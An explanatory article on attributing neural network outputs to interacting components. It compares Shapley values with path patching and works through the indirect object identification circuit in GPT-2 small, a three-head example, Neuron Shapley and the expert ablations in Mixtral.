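# Attributing outputs among interacting neural network components with Shapley values and path patching

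## Why changing one component at a time can mislead

Attribution means assigning responsibility for a neural network's output to the components that produced it. A component is any part that a researcher can alter separately, from a single artificial neuron to a whole layer. Attribution belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains models by their internal workings. The usual experiment alters one component, leaves the others alone and measures how much the output changes.

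Changing one component at a time works well when components contribute independently, but often they do not. Two components may do the same job, so that removing either one alone has no effect. They may also work only in combination, so that removing either one has the same effect as removing both. In both cases, the separate effects do not add up to the effect of removing both components. Shapley values and path patching are the two main responses to this problem. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, average a component's effect over many combinations of other components. Path patching changes only the information passing along a chosen route through the network.

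### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stack in terms of a residual stream. At each token position, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it.

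Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes how strongly the current position should attend to each earlier one, then adds a transformed copy of the information from those positions to the current position's stream. An MLP layer works on each position separately and passes its input through a large set of neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

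Textbook accounts describe the attention heads in a layer as a single unit whose stacked outputs are multiplied by one shared matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as running each head separately, multiplying its output by its own block of the matrix, and adding the results. A researcher can therefore remove one head's output from the sum and leave the others in place.

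The outputs add up in the stream, but their effects on the final answer need not, because later layers transform the sum nonlinearly through the softmax inside attention, the neurons' activation functions and a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that a component's effect does not depend on the rest of the model if everything downstream of the component is affine (a linear map plus a constant) over the range of the change. Otherwise the dependence can grow with how much the component changes, how much the rest of the model changes and how curved the downstream computation is. Artificial test models can hide the problem. Of 129 small transformers that other researchers had compiled from hand-written programs as benchmarks, 99 showed no such dependence.

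The same structure can be described as a computation graph whose nodes are the components. An edge runs from one component to another when the output of the first is an input to the second. Because all layers share the residual stream, a component has edges to many later components and one directly to the logits. A route is a path through this graph, and a circuit is a subset of components and edges that researchers claim produces some behaviour.

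### Ablation, patching and the logit difference

Ablating a component means replacing its output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Zero is the simplest choice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components depend on the typical output as a constant background. The paper instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. This removes the information that varies between those prompts and keeps what they share.

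Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from another particular run. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, the researcher picks a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which matches it except that the relevant information is missing or different. The researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves the component's output, then runs it on the other prompt with the saved output substituted and records how the result changes. Putting corrupted values into a clean run is called noising and the reverse is called denoising, and the two can identify different components.

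The corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Patching in values from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the components that represent the language, and may miss those that recall the fact.

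Most of these experiments need a single number for the result. A common choice is the logit difference, which is the score of the right answer minus the score of a chosen wrong answer. A component that raises both scores by the same amount doesn't change this difference. The scale is logarithmic, so a difference of 3.56 means the right answer is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### The indirect object identification task

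The figure of 3.56 is the average that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-2 small on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The prompt is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. To make corrupted prompts, the researchers replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name repeats and no answer stands out.

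They traced the behaviour to 26 of the 144 heads and sorted these into seven groups:

- Previous-token heads copy information about a token to the position just after it.
- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", attend to the first one, and signal that the name is a repeat.
- Induction heads produce much the same signal by another method, which depends on the previous-token heads.
- S-inhibition heads carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" (S stands for the subject).
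- Name movers attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.
- Negative name movers lower the score of the names they attend to.
- Backup name movers do little in the intact model and take over the copying after the ablation of the name movers.

The circuit has since become the standard test case for attribution methods. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports the same main steps in the larger GPT-2 medium. The circuit also contains both situations in which single changes can mislead. The name movers depend on a chain of earlier heads, and they have substitutes. Wang and colleagues discovered the substitutes by accident when, as a check, they ablated all three name movers at once and the logit difference dropped by only 5%.

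### Measuring an interaction

A value function makes the trouble exact. Let v(S) be the network's output, for instance its logit difference, when only the components in the set S are intact and the others under study are ablated. The set S is called a coalition. For two components A and B, with the rest of the network held fixed, the interaction is

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(A alone) − v(B alone) + v(neither).

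Grouping the terms differently shows what the formula measures. It equals [v(both) − v(B alone)] − [v(A alone) − v(neither)], which is the contribution of A when B is intact minus the contribution of A when B is ablated. If B makes no difference to what A contributes, the interaction is zero. A positive interaction means that the intact components need each other, and a negative one means that they substitute for each other. The formula also connects single ablations with joint ones:

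cost of ablating both = cost of ablating A + cost of ablating B − I(A, B).

Some papers, including the one by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, measure the damage from ablation, while this formula measures the remaining performance. This difference reverses the sign of the result for a pair of components.

The table below uses simple logical rules to show the possible patterns. The output is 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise, except in the first row, where A and B each add 1 independently.

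| Rule | v(neither) | v(A alone) | v(B alone) | v(both) | Cost of ablating A or B singly | Cost of ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

Under AND, each component looks responsible for the entire output, so the two drops in output add up to twice the output itself. Under OR, neither component looks responsible for anything. XOR gives 1 when exactly one component is intact, so ablating A raises the output if B is intact and lowers it if B is ablated. A researcher who ablated A only with B intact would conclude that A is harmful.

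Three or more components can have an interaction that doesn't show up in any pair. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) analysed an XOR of three inputs, replacing ablated inputs with random bits. Replacing any one input makes the output equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the other two are. Each pair on its own therefore has an interaction of zero, and the whole effect comes from the three inputs together.

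Real networks contain rough versions of these rules. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) sorted the edges of GPT-2 small's IOI circuit into AND, OR and additive gates by comparing the edges that noising and denoising each identified. The OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, as one would expect if OR gates join backups and AND gates join successive or complementary steps. When they tested the gates by removing edges, removing one edge of an OR gate changed the output little, and removing a second edge of an AND gate added little to the damage from the first. The test is weaker evidence for the OR gates than it seems, because they classified an edge as OR only if noising had already failed to detect it.

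Aghilar and colleagues measured all 1,024 coalitions of ten IOI heads. The contribution of head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), a name mover, ranged from −1.21 to +0.19 in logit difference depending on which of the other nine heads were intact. Head 9.9, another name mover, contributed −0.05 on its own and +0.53 in the most favourable coalition. An experiment that alters one head in one setting measures only one value in such a range.

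The same thing happens between whole groups of heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the 26 heads of the IOI circuit with the 118 heads outside it. Ablating the outside heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated. So ablating all 144 heads lowered the logit difference less (3.68) than ablating the circuit alone (about 4.75). Whether the outside heads help or hurt the model on this task depends on whether the circuit is intact.

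MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that a researcher who does not measure interactions is assuming that they are zero. They suggest a check that takes little compute: ablate a group of components together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each one alone. A mismatch proves that some interaction exists but does not locate it. A match is less informative, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

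### Three heads and a logit difference of 4

In a simple example with three heads, a feeder head F supplies information to two later heads, a primary head P and a backup head B. Either P or B can use this information to write the answer to the output. The logit difference is 4 if F and at least one of P and B are intact, and 0 otherwise.

| Intact heads | Logit difference v |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
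| F | 0 |
| P | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| P, B | 0 |
| F, P | 4 |
| F, B | 4 |
| F, P, B | 4 |

In the IOI circuit, F corresponds to an S-inhibition head, P to a name mover and B to a backup name mover. The match is loose because real backups make up for only part of a loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of ablating each head alone.

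Ablating F lowers the output by 4, because P and B have no effect without it. Ablating P or B alone changes nothing. A ranking by single ablations would therefore put F first and give P and B scores of 0, even though ablating both lowers the output by 4, to 0. With F intact, the interaction of P and B is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4, the pattern of an OR gate. The interaction of F and P is 0 while B is intact and +4 once B is ablated, because P is necessary only when B cannot substitute for it.

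The quick check for interactions fails on this example when applied to all three heads. Ablating the heads one at a time has effects of 4, 0 and 0, which add up to 4, and ablating all three together also has an effect of 4 because the interactions cancel. The check does detect the interaction between P and B when applied to those two heads alone, because their single effects add up to 0 and their joint effect is 4.

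Even the full table of eight values doesn't show which heads carry the information in the intact model, because different mechanisms can produce the same values. In one, P writes the answer and its output suppresses B, which becomes active only when P is removed. In another, P and B both write the answer every time, but a later layer caps the total, so two copies have no more effect than one. In the intact model, all of the information reaches the output through P under the first mechanism and through both heads under the second.

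How much of the 4 belongs to each head is a separate question from which routes it travelled along. Interpretability researchers have offered four kinds of answer. Shapley values divide the 4 by averaging each head's marginal contribution over all the orders in which the heads could be restored, which gives 2⅔ to F and ⅔ each to P and B. Path patching changes the information carried by one route, such as the one from F through P to the output, keeps every other route at its original value, and measures how much of the 4 disappears. Some researchers would instead report the −4 interaction between P and B as a finding about the pair, without splitting it between them. Others hold that one additive score per component, or a set of components selected by a learned mask, is enough if it predicts the effects of further ablations.

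## The case for Shapley values: averaging over coalitions

Supporters of Shapley values argue that a component's effect differs from coalition to coalition, as Aghilar and colleagues showed by measuring ten IOI heads, and that the intact network is only one of many coalitions. The Shapley value averages the component's effect over all of them, with weights that follow from a few conditions on fair division.

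Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and divide what they earn. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as the amount a player can expect to add to a randomly formed coalition. In a neural network, the components are the players, and v(S) is what coalition S earns. The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that does not contain it is v(S with i) − v(S).

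Shapley had to assume that all players measure their gains on one scale, such as money. Applying his method to a network doesn't require this assumption, because v is a number that the researcher measures. But the researcher also chooses v, and the results depend on that choice. Components' scores for a model's overall accuracy can differ greatly from their scores for its accuracy on one kind of input.

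### Two equivalent formulas

One formula uses random orders. Start with all n components ablated and restore them one at a time, in an order drawn at random from the n! possible orders. The Shapley value of i is the average change in v at the moment when i returns:

φ(i) = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of [v(components before i, with i) − v(components before i)].

The other formula runs over subsets and gives the same result:

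φ(i) = sum over all S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where |S| is the number of components in S. The weight is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the components before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, write the weights in a form that amounts to averaging the marginal contribution over all coalitions of the same size, and then averaging over the sizes, so every size counts equally. With ten heads, a given head can join 126 coalitions of four other heads but only one coalition of all nine. That one coalition has a weight of 1/10, as much as the 126 coalitions of four together. Single ablation measures the head's contribution to the coalition of all the other heads, which has a weight of only 1/n in the Shapley value when there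 are n heads.

### The three heads in all six orders

In the three-head example, the logit difference is 4 only when the feeder head F and at least one of P and B are intact. The table shows how much restoring each head adds to the logit difference.

| Order of restoration | F adds | P adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, P, B | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| F, B, P | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| P, F, B | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| P, B, F | 4 | 0 | 0 |
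| B, F, P | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B, P, F | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The head that completes a working combination receives the whole 4. F completes it in the four orders where P or B has already returned. In the other two orders, F returns first, and whichever of P or B returns second completes it. The three values add up to 4, and P and B each receive some credit, whereas single ablation gave all 4 to F.

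Shapley's 1967 paper contains the same game in another form. Each trader owns a left or a right glove, a pair sells for $1, and an odd glove is worthless. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove has a value of 0.667 and the other two have 0.167 each. These are the values of F, P and B divided by 4. Shapley compared this division with a competitive market, in which the price of the good in oversupply falls to zero. The market result matches single ablation, because either right glove is dispensable while the other is available. Under the Shapley value, the owner of the scarce glove still gets the most credit, but the other owners get some because each of them could supply the missing half of the pair.

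A third version of the formula, which Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues attribute to the game theorist Guillermo Owen in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), relates single ablation to the Shapley value. Each component other than i is intact with probability q, independently of the rest. The Shapley value of i is its expected marginal contribution, averaged over all values of q from 0 to 1. F contributes 4 unless P and B are both ablated, so its expected contribution is 4[1 − (1 − q)²], which averages 8/3. P contributes 4 when F is intact and B is ablated, so its expected contribution is 4q(1 − q), which averages 2/3. Single ablation corresponds to q = 1, where F contributes 4 and P contributes nothing. P's expected contribution is largest at q = 1/2, where F is most likely to be intact while B is ablated.

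### The axioms

Many other weightings are possible. Supporters prefer this one because it is the only rule that meets four conditions for every possible value function:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(all components) − v(no components). Game theorists set the value of the empty coalition to zero, but a network with every studied component ablated usually still has some output, so the baseline has to come off.
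- Symmetry: two components receive equal values if each adds the same amount as the other to every coalition that contains neither.
- Null player: a component that never changes v receives zero.
- Additivity: if v is the sum of two value functions, each component's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Because Shapley values are additive, a component's score on a set of prompts is the average of its scores on the individual prompts. Its score for the logit difference is its score for the right answer's logit minus its score for the wrong answer's logit. Ghorbani and Zou give the example of a medical model that several hospitals use. Each hospital can compute scores on its private data, and the developers can add up the scores without seeing the data.

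Single ablation meets every condition except efficiency, which it violates for AND and OR gates. In the three-head example, though, the scores of 4, 0 and 0 add up to 4, and P and B receive equal scores, so efficiency and symmetry alone cannot rule these scores out.

Additivity lets us find each head's Shapley value by adding up its values in simpler games. The example's value function is the sum of three such games: +4 if F and P are both intact, +4 if F and B are both intact, and −4 if all three are intact. The third game prevents double counting when P and B are both intact. In each game, any head that does not affect the value is a null player and receives zero. The other heads are symmetric, so they share the amount equally.

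| Part of the value function | F | P | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 if F and P are intact | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| +4 if F and B are intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −4 if F, P and B are intact | −4/3 | −4/3 | −4/3 |
| Total | 8/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Any value function is the sum of a constant and parts of this kind, one for each group of components. The axioms determine how to divide each part, so there is only one way to divide the whole.

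Other sets of conditions lead to the same formula. Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, replaced additivity and the null-player condition with monotonicity, which requires that a player's value not fall when a change in the game lowers none of the player's marginal contributions to coalitions. This helps the case for Shapley values, because monotonicity is easier to defend than additivity as a requirement on credit. But the argument still requires efficiency, so a researcher who sees no reason for scores to add up to the total has no reason on these grounds to prefer the Shapley value to single ablation.

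### From lesion experiments to network components

Biologists encountered the problem of substitutes before interpretability researchers did. To find out what a gene or brain region does, they disable it and observe what changes. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) point out in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* that most such studies disabled one element at a time and often saw little effect, perhaps because of duplicate genes, alternative pathways and overlapping functions.

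In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) proposed a remedy called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. The experimenter disables many different combinations of elements, measures performance each time, treats the results as a cooperative game and computes each element's Shapley value. The method was first applied to a computer model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, and to experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

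Kaufman and colleagues then applied the method to yeast and worms. In yeast they studied five genes involved in repairing DNA after ultraviolet damage. They had survival data for 21 of the 32 possible combinations of intact and deleted genes, and used a regression model to predict the other 11. Two genes, RAD18 and REV3, had the highest values. In the worm *C. elegans* they reanalysed experiments in which other researchers had destroyed pairs of sensory neurons with a laser and tested how well the worms moved towards chemicals. One pair, ASE, was the most important for all four chemicals. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that on average the worms found the chemicals more easily without it. This fits other experiments showing that ASH helps worms avoid toxic substances.

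Missing data weaken these results. The worm experiments covered only 31 of the 256 combinations of eight neuron pairs, and the regression model predicted the rest. On held-out experiments, the model explained 65% to 80% of the variation, depending on the chemical. Kaufman and colleagues argue that averaging over many coalitions cancels out much of the prediction error, but this works only if the predictions have no systematic bias.

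Artificial networks remove this obstacle. A researcher can run any coalition, undo the ablation and run another on the same inputs. The number of coalitions still doubles with each added component, so studies of large networks sample orderings of the components instead of running every coalition.

### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou applied the approach to large image classifiers in 2020. They mainly tested it on Inception-v3, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The components were the network's 17,216 filters, each scanning an image or an earlier layer's output for one pattern. They used mean ablation, with the network's accuracy as the value function, and concentrated their sampling on identifying the 100 most important filters rather than measuring every score precisely.

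Most scores were close to zero. Ablating the 10 highest-scoring filters cut accuracy on test images from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top 20 cut it to 8%. Ablating 20 random filters made no difference.

The random comparison is easy to beat. If only a few of the 17,216 filters matter, a random 20 will almost always miss them, since the chance of picking even one of the top 20 is about 2%. The result shows that the network depends on a very small set of filters and that Shapley values can find such a set, but not that averaging over coalitions was necessary to find it.

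Ghorbani and Zou also compared Shapley values with a more demanding baseline, neuron conductance, which uses gradients (the sensitivity of the output to small changes) and takes a similar amount of computation. Accuracy fell to chance after removing the top 30 filters by Shapley value, but only after removing about twice as many by conductance. They also scored filters separately for individual object classes. Removing the top 10 filters for carousels left 20% accuracy on that class when filters were ranked by Shapley value and 64% when ranked by conductance.

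For four classes, they compared the Shapley ranking with three simpler ones: the size of each filter's weights, the strength of its response, and the drop in performance after ablating that filter alone. Removing the filters ranked highest by Shapley value hurt performance on the class more than removing those ranked highest by any of the simpler methods. This is direct evidence that averaging over coalitions can improve on single ablation, though it covers only four classes in one image network.

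Ghorbani and Zou also tested negative scores, using a smaller network that classified faces by gender and was much less accurate on the faces of Black women. They scored its 2,976 filters by their effect on accuracy across a benchmark balanced by gender and race, then ablated those with the most negative scores. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Ablating 105 filters chosen by conductance raised the average only to 88.7%. An improvement is stronger evidence than a collapse, because far fewer kinds of damage raise a network's accuracy than lower it.

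The scores also changed with the value function. When Ghorbani and Zou scored Inception-v3's filters by how much they helped an attacker fool the network with slightly altered images, the new scores had a rank correlation of only 0.3 with the accuracy scores. Ablating the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 74% to 67%. An attacker who knew about the ablation could still design a new attack.

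### The experts in Mixtral

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues applied multi-perturbation analysis to Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model from Mistral AI. Each of its 32 layers contains eight subnetworks called experts, and a small routing network selects two of them for each token. The researchers treated the 256 experts as the components and ablated an expert by leaving out its contribution to the layer's output.

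Dixit and colleagues scored every expert on nine tasks: addition, subtraction and multiplication of large numbers, identifying the language of a sentence for five languages, and naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 of the 256! possible orders. In the first six layers, an expert that scored highly on one task tended to score highly on all of them. In later layers, an expert's scores were similar within a domain, such as arithmetic, but differed sharply between domains.

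One expert in an early layer stood out in every domain. Removing it alone lowered average accuracy across the tasks by 16 points, from 87.8%. Removing the other seven experts in the same layer caused no significant drop.

Dixit and colleagues then tested whether the arithmetic scores carried over to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems written in words, on which the model scored about 65%. The results were:

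- Removing the lowest-ranked expert raised accuracy slightly.
- Removing the five lowest-ranked experts lowered it by an average of 4 points.
- Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts, about 27% of the total, lowered it by 14 points.
- Removing a single high-ranked expert did about as much damage as removing the lowest 70.
- Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced accuracy to zero.

The ranking is clearly informative, since removing the top 40 experts did far more harm than removing the bottom 70. It also transferred from bare sums to word problems, which is a better test than measuring damage on the tasks that produced the scores. But Dixit and colleagues did not remove 70 random experts for comparison, so the 14-point loss could be smaller than, or similar to, the loss from an arbitrary selection. They also did not test a ranking by single ablation, which would have identified the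 dominant early expert, because removing that expert alone revealed its importance. The damage from removing the top 40 presumably includes the effect of this one expert.

### Whether a simpler ranking would do as well

Removal tests can distinguish two rankings only where they disagree. In the three-head example, Shapley values and single ablation both rank F first and tie P and B, so removing the top head destroys the output in both cases.

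The rankings differ if the network also contains a minor head M that adds 0.5 to the logit difference regardless of which other heads are intact. M then scores 0.5 under both methods. Single ablation ranks it above P and B, which score 0, while Shapley values rank it below them, since they score 2/3 each. If a researcher removes the two lowest-ranked heads, using the single-ablation ranking means removing P and B, which loses 4 of the total 4.5, while using the Shapley ranking means removing M and either P or B, which loses only 0.5.

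The advantage disappears if M adds 1 instead of 0.5. Both methods then rank P and B lowest, and removing these two heads lowers the output by 4, although their Shapley values add up to only 4/3. Efficiency guarantees the correct sum only for the full set of components, not for smaller groups. Because a Shapley value is an average over coalitions, a component with a low value may still be unsafe to remove along with its substitutes.

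How closely simple measures match Shapley values also depends on how the network was trained. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits and compared each neuron's Shapley value with the average size of its weights. With ordinary training, the correlation was close to zero in networks of up to about 50 neurons. When training penalised weights by their absolute size, the correlation was high for networks of any width. Ranking neurons by weight in those networks would give much the same order as ranking them by Shapley value, with almost no computation.

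For mixture-of-experts models, the candidates that need the least compute are routing statistics, such as how often the router selects an expert. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether these statistics predict the effect of intervening on an expert for individual tokens in OLMoE-1B-7B, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. None of the statistics was a reliable predictor in any model, and the effects were small at best across 60 combinations of statistic and layer. Engmann and colleagues concluded that existing pruning methods work because early layers are so redundant that most ways of choosing experts give similar results.

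For the Mixtral study, this finding supports scoring experts by ablating them rather than by watching the router. But it also offers another explanation for why the model tolerated losing its 70 lowest-ranked experts, since redundancy might have protected it under many other rankings. Mixtral was not among the three models, so only a direct comparison on Mixtral could show whether the ranking mattered.

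The same caution applies to methods that borrow the Shapley formula but do not ablate anything. *SHAPE* (2026) chooses which experts to prune using records of which experts the router selected together. It assigns a utility to each combination that occurred and divides it equally among the members. The paper presents this as a Shapley-style approximation and does not aim to recover the exact value. The axioms therefore do not guarantee that its scores reflect what the experts cause.

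### Attention heads

Work on attention heads has mostly used older and smaller models. In *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, Fekete and Bjerva (2024) studied BERT and RoBERTa, two language models with 144 heads each. They trained a small add-on to each model to judge which of two sentences was grammatical. They then estimated every head's Shapley value for accuracy on 67 grammatical constructions, such as agreement between subject and verb.

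Each construction now had a list of 144 scores, and Fekete and Bjerva sorted the constructions into ten clusters with similar lists. Related constructions were often in the same cluster, and six of the ten clusters were largely the same in both models. To check the clusters in BERT, they removed the ten heads with the highest scores for one construction and measured accuracy on the others. In three of the six shared clusters, accuracy fell significantly more on constructions in the same cluster than on those outside it. Random clusters rarely produced this result.

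This tests whether the scores identify heads that matter for one kind of grammar in particular, which a general collapse in accuracy cannot show. It does not show whether single ablation would have produced the same clusters. The sampling method also skipped coalitions with fewer than half the heads intact, so the scores estimate an average over only the larger coalitions. Fekete and Bjerva ablated heads by setting them to zero, which they acknowledge can harm a model in ways unrelated to a head's importance.

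*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a very different value function for heads in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama. It calculates the worth of a coalition from the entropy of its heads' attention patterns, a measure of how varied they are. A head whose attention varies greatly can therefore score highly without affecting the answer. The calculation also keeps only the parts of the value function that involve one or two heads. Applied to the ablation values of F, P and B, this would omit the −4 term for all three heads and give scores of 4, 2 and 2, which add up to twice the actual output.

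Exact Shapley values are easy to compute when there are few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies the Shapley formula inside a single attention head, to the query, key and value channels through which the head receives information. The query and key channels determine where the head attends, and the value channel determines what it copies. Each channel can carry information from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are only eight coalitions per head. The three Shapley values add up to the difference between the head's importance when all channels are clean and its importance when all are corrupted. The method then uses these values to estimate how much each earlier component matters to the head through each channel, and includes these estimates in a map of connections.

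## The case for path patching: isolating the routes between components

Supporters of path patching want to know which components pass information to which others as a network produces its output, and what effect that information has on the components that receive it. A Shapley value doesn't show this, because it gives each component a single number. A component's output enters the residual stream, where many later components can use it. The same output may raise the right answer's score through one of them and lower it through another, but the Shapley value shows only the net effect.

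Wang and colleagues found that two duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, 0.1 and 3.0, raise the logit difference through the values of the S-inhibition heads (what those heads copy) but lower it through the keys, which help determine where the S-inhibition heads attend.

Philosophers have long discussed a similar case. Birth-control pills raise the risk of thrombosis by producing a chemical in the blood, but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. Weinberger, in *Path-Specific Effects*, defines the effect along one path as how much the outcome would change if a change in the cause travelled only along that path. He criticises earlier philosophers for explaining the pill's double effect by separating women into populations in which the pill acts differently. A supporter of path patching could object to Shapley values on similar grounds. Averaging over coalitions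 describes how a component's contribution varies between differently ablated networks, but a helpful route and a harmful one can both be active in the intact network on a single prompt.

### The four passes

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in 2022 to find the IOI circuit. Each experiment has a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver. The receiver is either an input to a later head (its query, key or value) or the final state of the residual stream. The experiment takes four runs of the model:

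1. Run the corrupted prompt and save every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt and save every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Freeze every other head at its clean output, recompute the MLP layers and layer normalisation, and record what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only the receiver to its recorded value. Everything after the receiver responds as it normally would.

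The drop in logit difference between the ordinary clean run and the fourth run measures the importance of the connection. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

Path patching differs from activation patching in that it freezes the other heads during the third run. Merullo and colleagues explain that if a researcher patches a head and lets the rest of the model recompute, the change in the logits could come from that head or from any later component it influenced. Freezing the other heads prevents the sender from affecting the receiver through a third head. When the receiver is the final residual stream, path patching measures the sender's direct effect on the output.

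Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers unfrozen because they were mapping attention heads and treated the MLP layers as part of the connections between heads. An MLP layer can transform what one head has written before another head uses it. Freezing the MLP layers would leave only the information that passes straight along the residual stream. That could miss a lot, because ablating all the MLP layers after the first made GPT-2 small unable to do the task, although ablating any one of them did little harm. The disadvantage of leaving them unfrozen is that a connection between two heads in the circuit may depend on MLP layers that the circuit diagram leaves out.

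Path patching can distinguish mechanisms that ablation cannot. In the three-head example, P might suppress B, or both heads might write the answer and a later layer might cap the total. In either case, ablating P or B alone changes nothing. A researcher can tell the two apart by patching the direct connection from P to the output while freezing B. If P was suppressing B, B stays inactive and the logit difference falls from 4 to 0. If both heads were writing the answer, B still writes it and the logit difference stays at 4.

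### Working backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, repeatedly looking for heads that affected the components they had already found. They first patched the direct connection from each of the 144 heads to the logits at the last position in the sentence. Patching these connections caused large drops in the logit difference for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and large rises for heads 10.7 and 11.10.

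The researchers examined where these heads attend and what they write. The first three put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary". In a separate test, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads name movers and the other two negative name movers.

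Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers' attention. They patched the name movers' queries because the values seemed simply to copy the input tokens, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its keys to contain much about the task. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a large effect through the queries. Patching all four connections together moved the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John", so these are the S-inhibition heads.

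The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John". Patching their values revealed four earlier heads that act at that position. Two are duplicate-token heads, which attend back to the first "John". The other two are induction heads, which attend to the token just after it. Patching the induction heads' keys at that token identified the two previous-token heads they depend on, 2.2 and 4.11.

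Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by ablating the three name movers and repeating the first step. They counted eight heads as backups, each with a direct effect above 2% after the ablation and not already in another group. Head 10.7 lowered the logit difference before the ablation but raised it afterward. The effect of a route, like that of a component, can therefore depend on which other parts of the network are intact.

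Path patching shows that a connection matters, but not what information it carries. To find out what the S-inhibition heads send, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from sentences with different names or with the names in different positions. The resulting logit differences were close to a sum of two parts, 2.31 for the position of the first "John" and 0.99 for the name itself, so most of the signal concerns the repeated name's position.

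A map of this kind should predict how the model fails. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length alone did not cause the errors. This supports the account of the mechanism, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

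Merullo and colleagues tested the map more demandingly by using path patching on GPT-2 medium for both the IOI task and a task in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and names the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads for the colour task, 25 were also among the most important for IOI. But the inhibition heads were slightly harmful in the colour task, where patching their connections to the mover heads' queries improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%.

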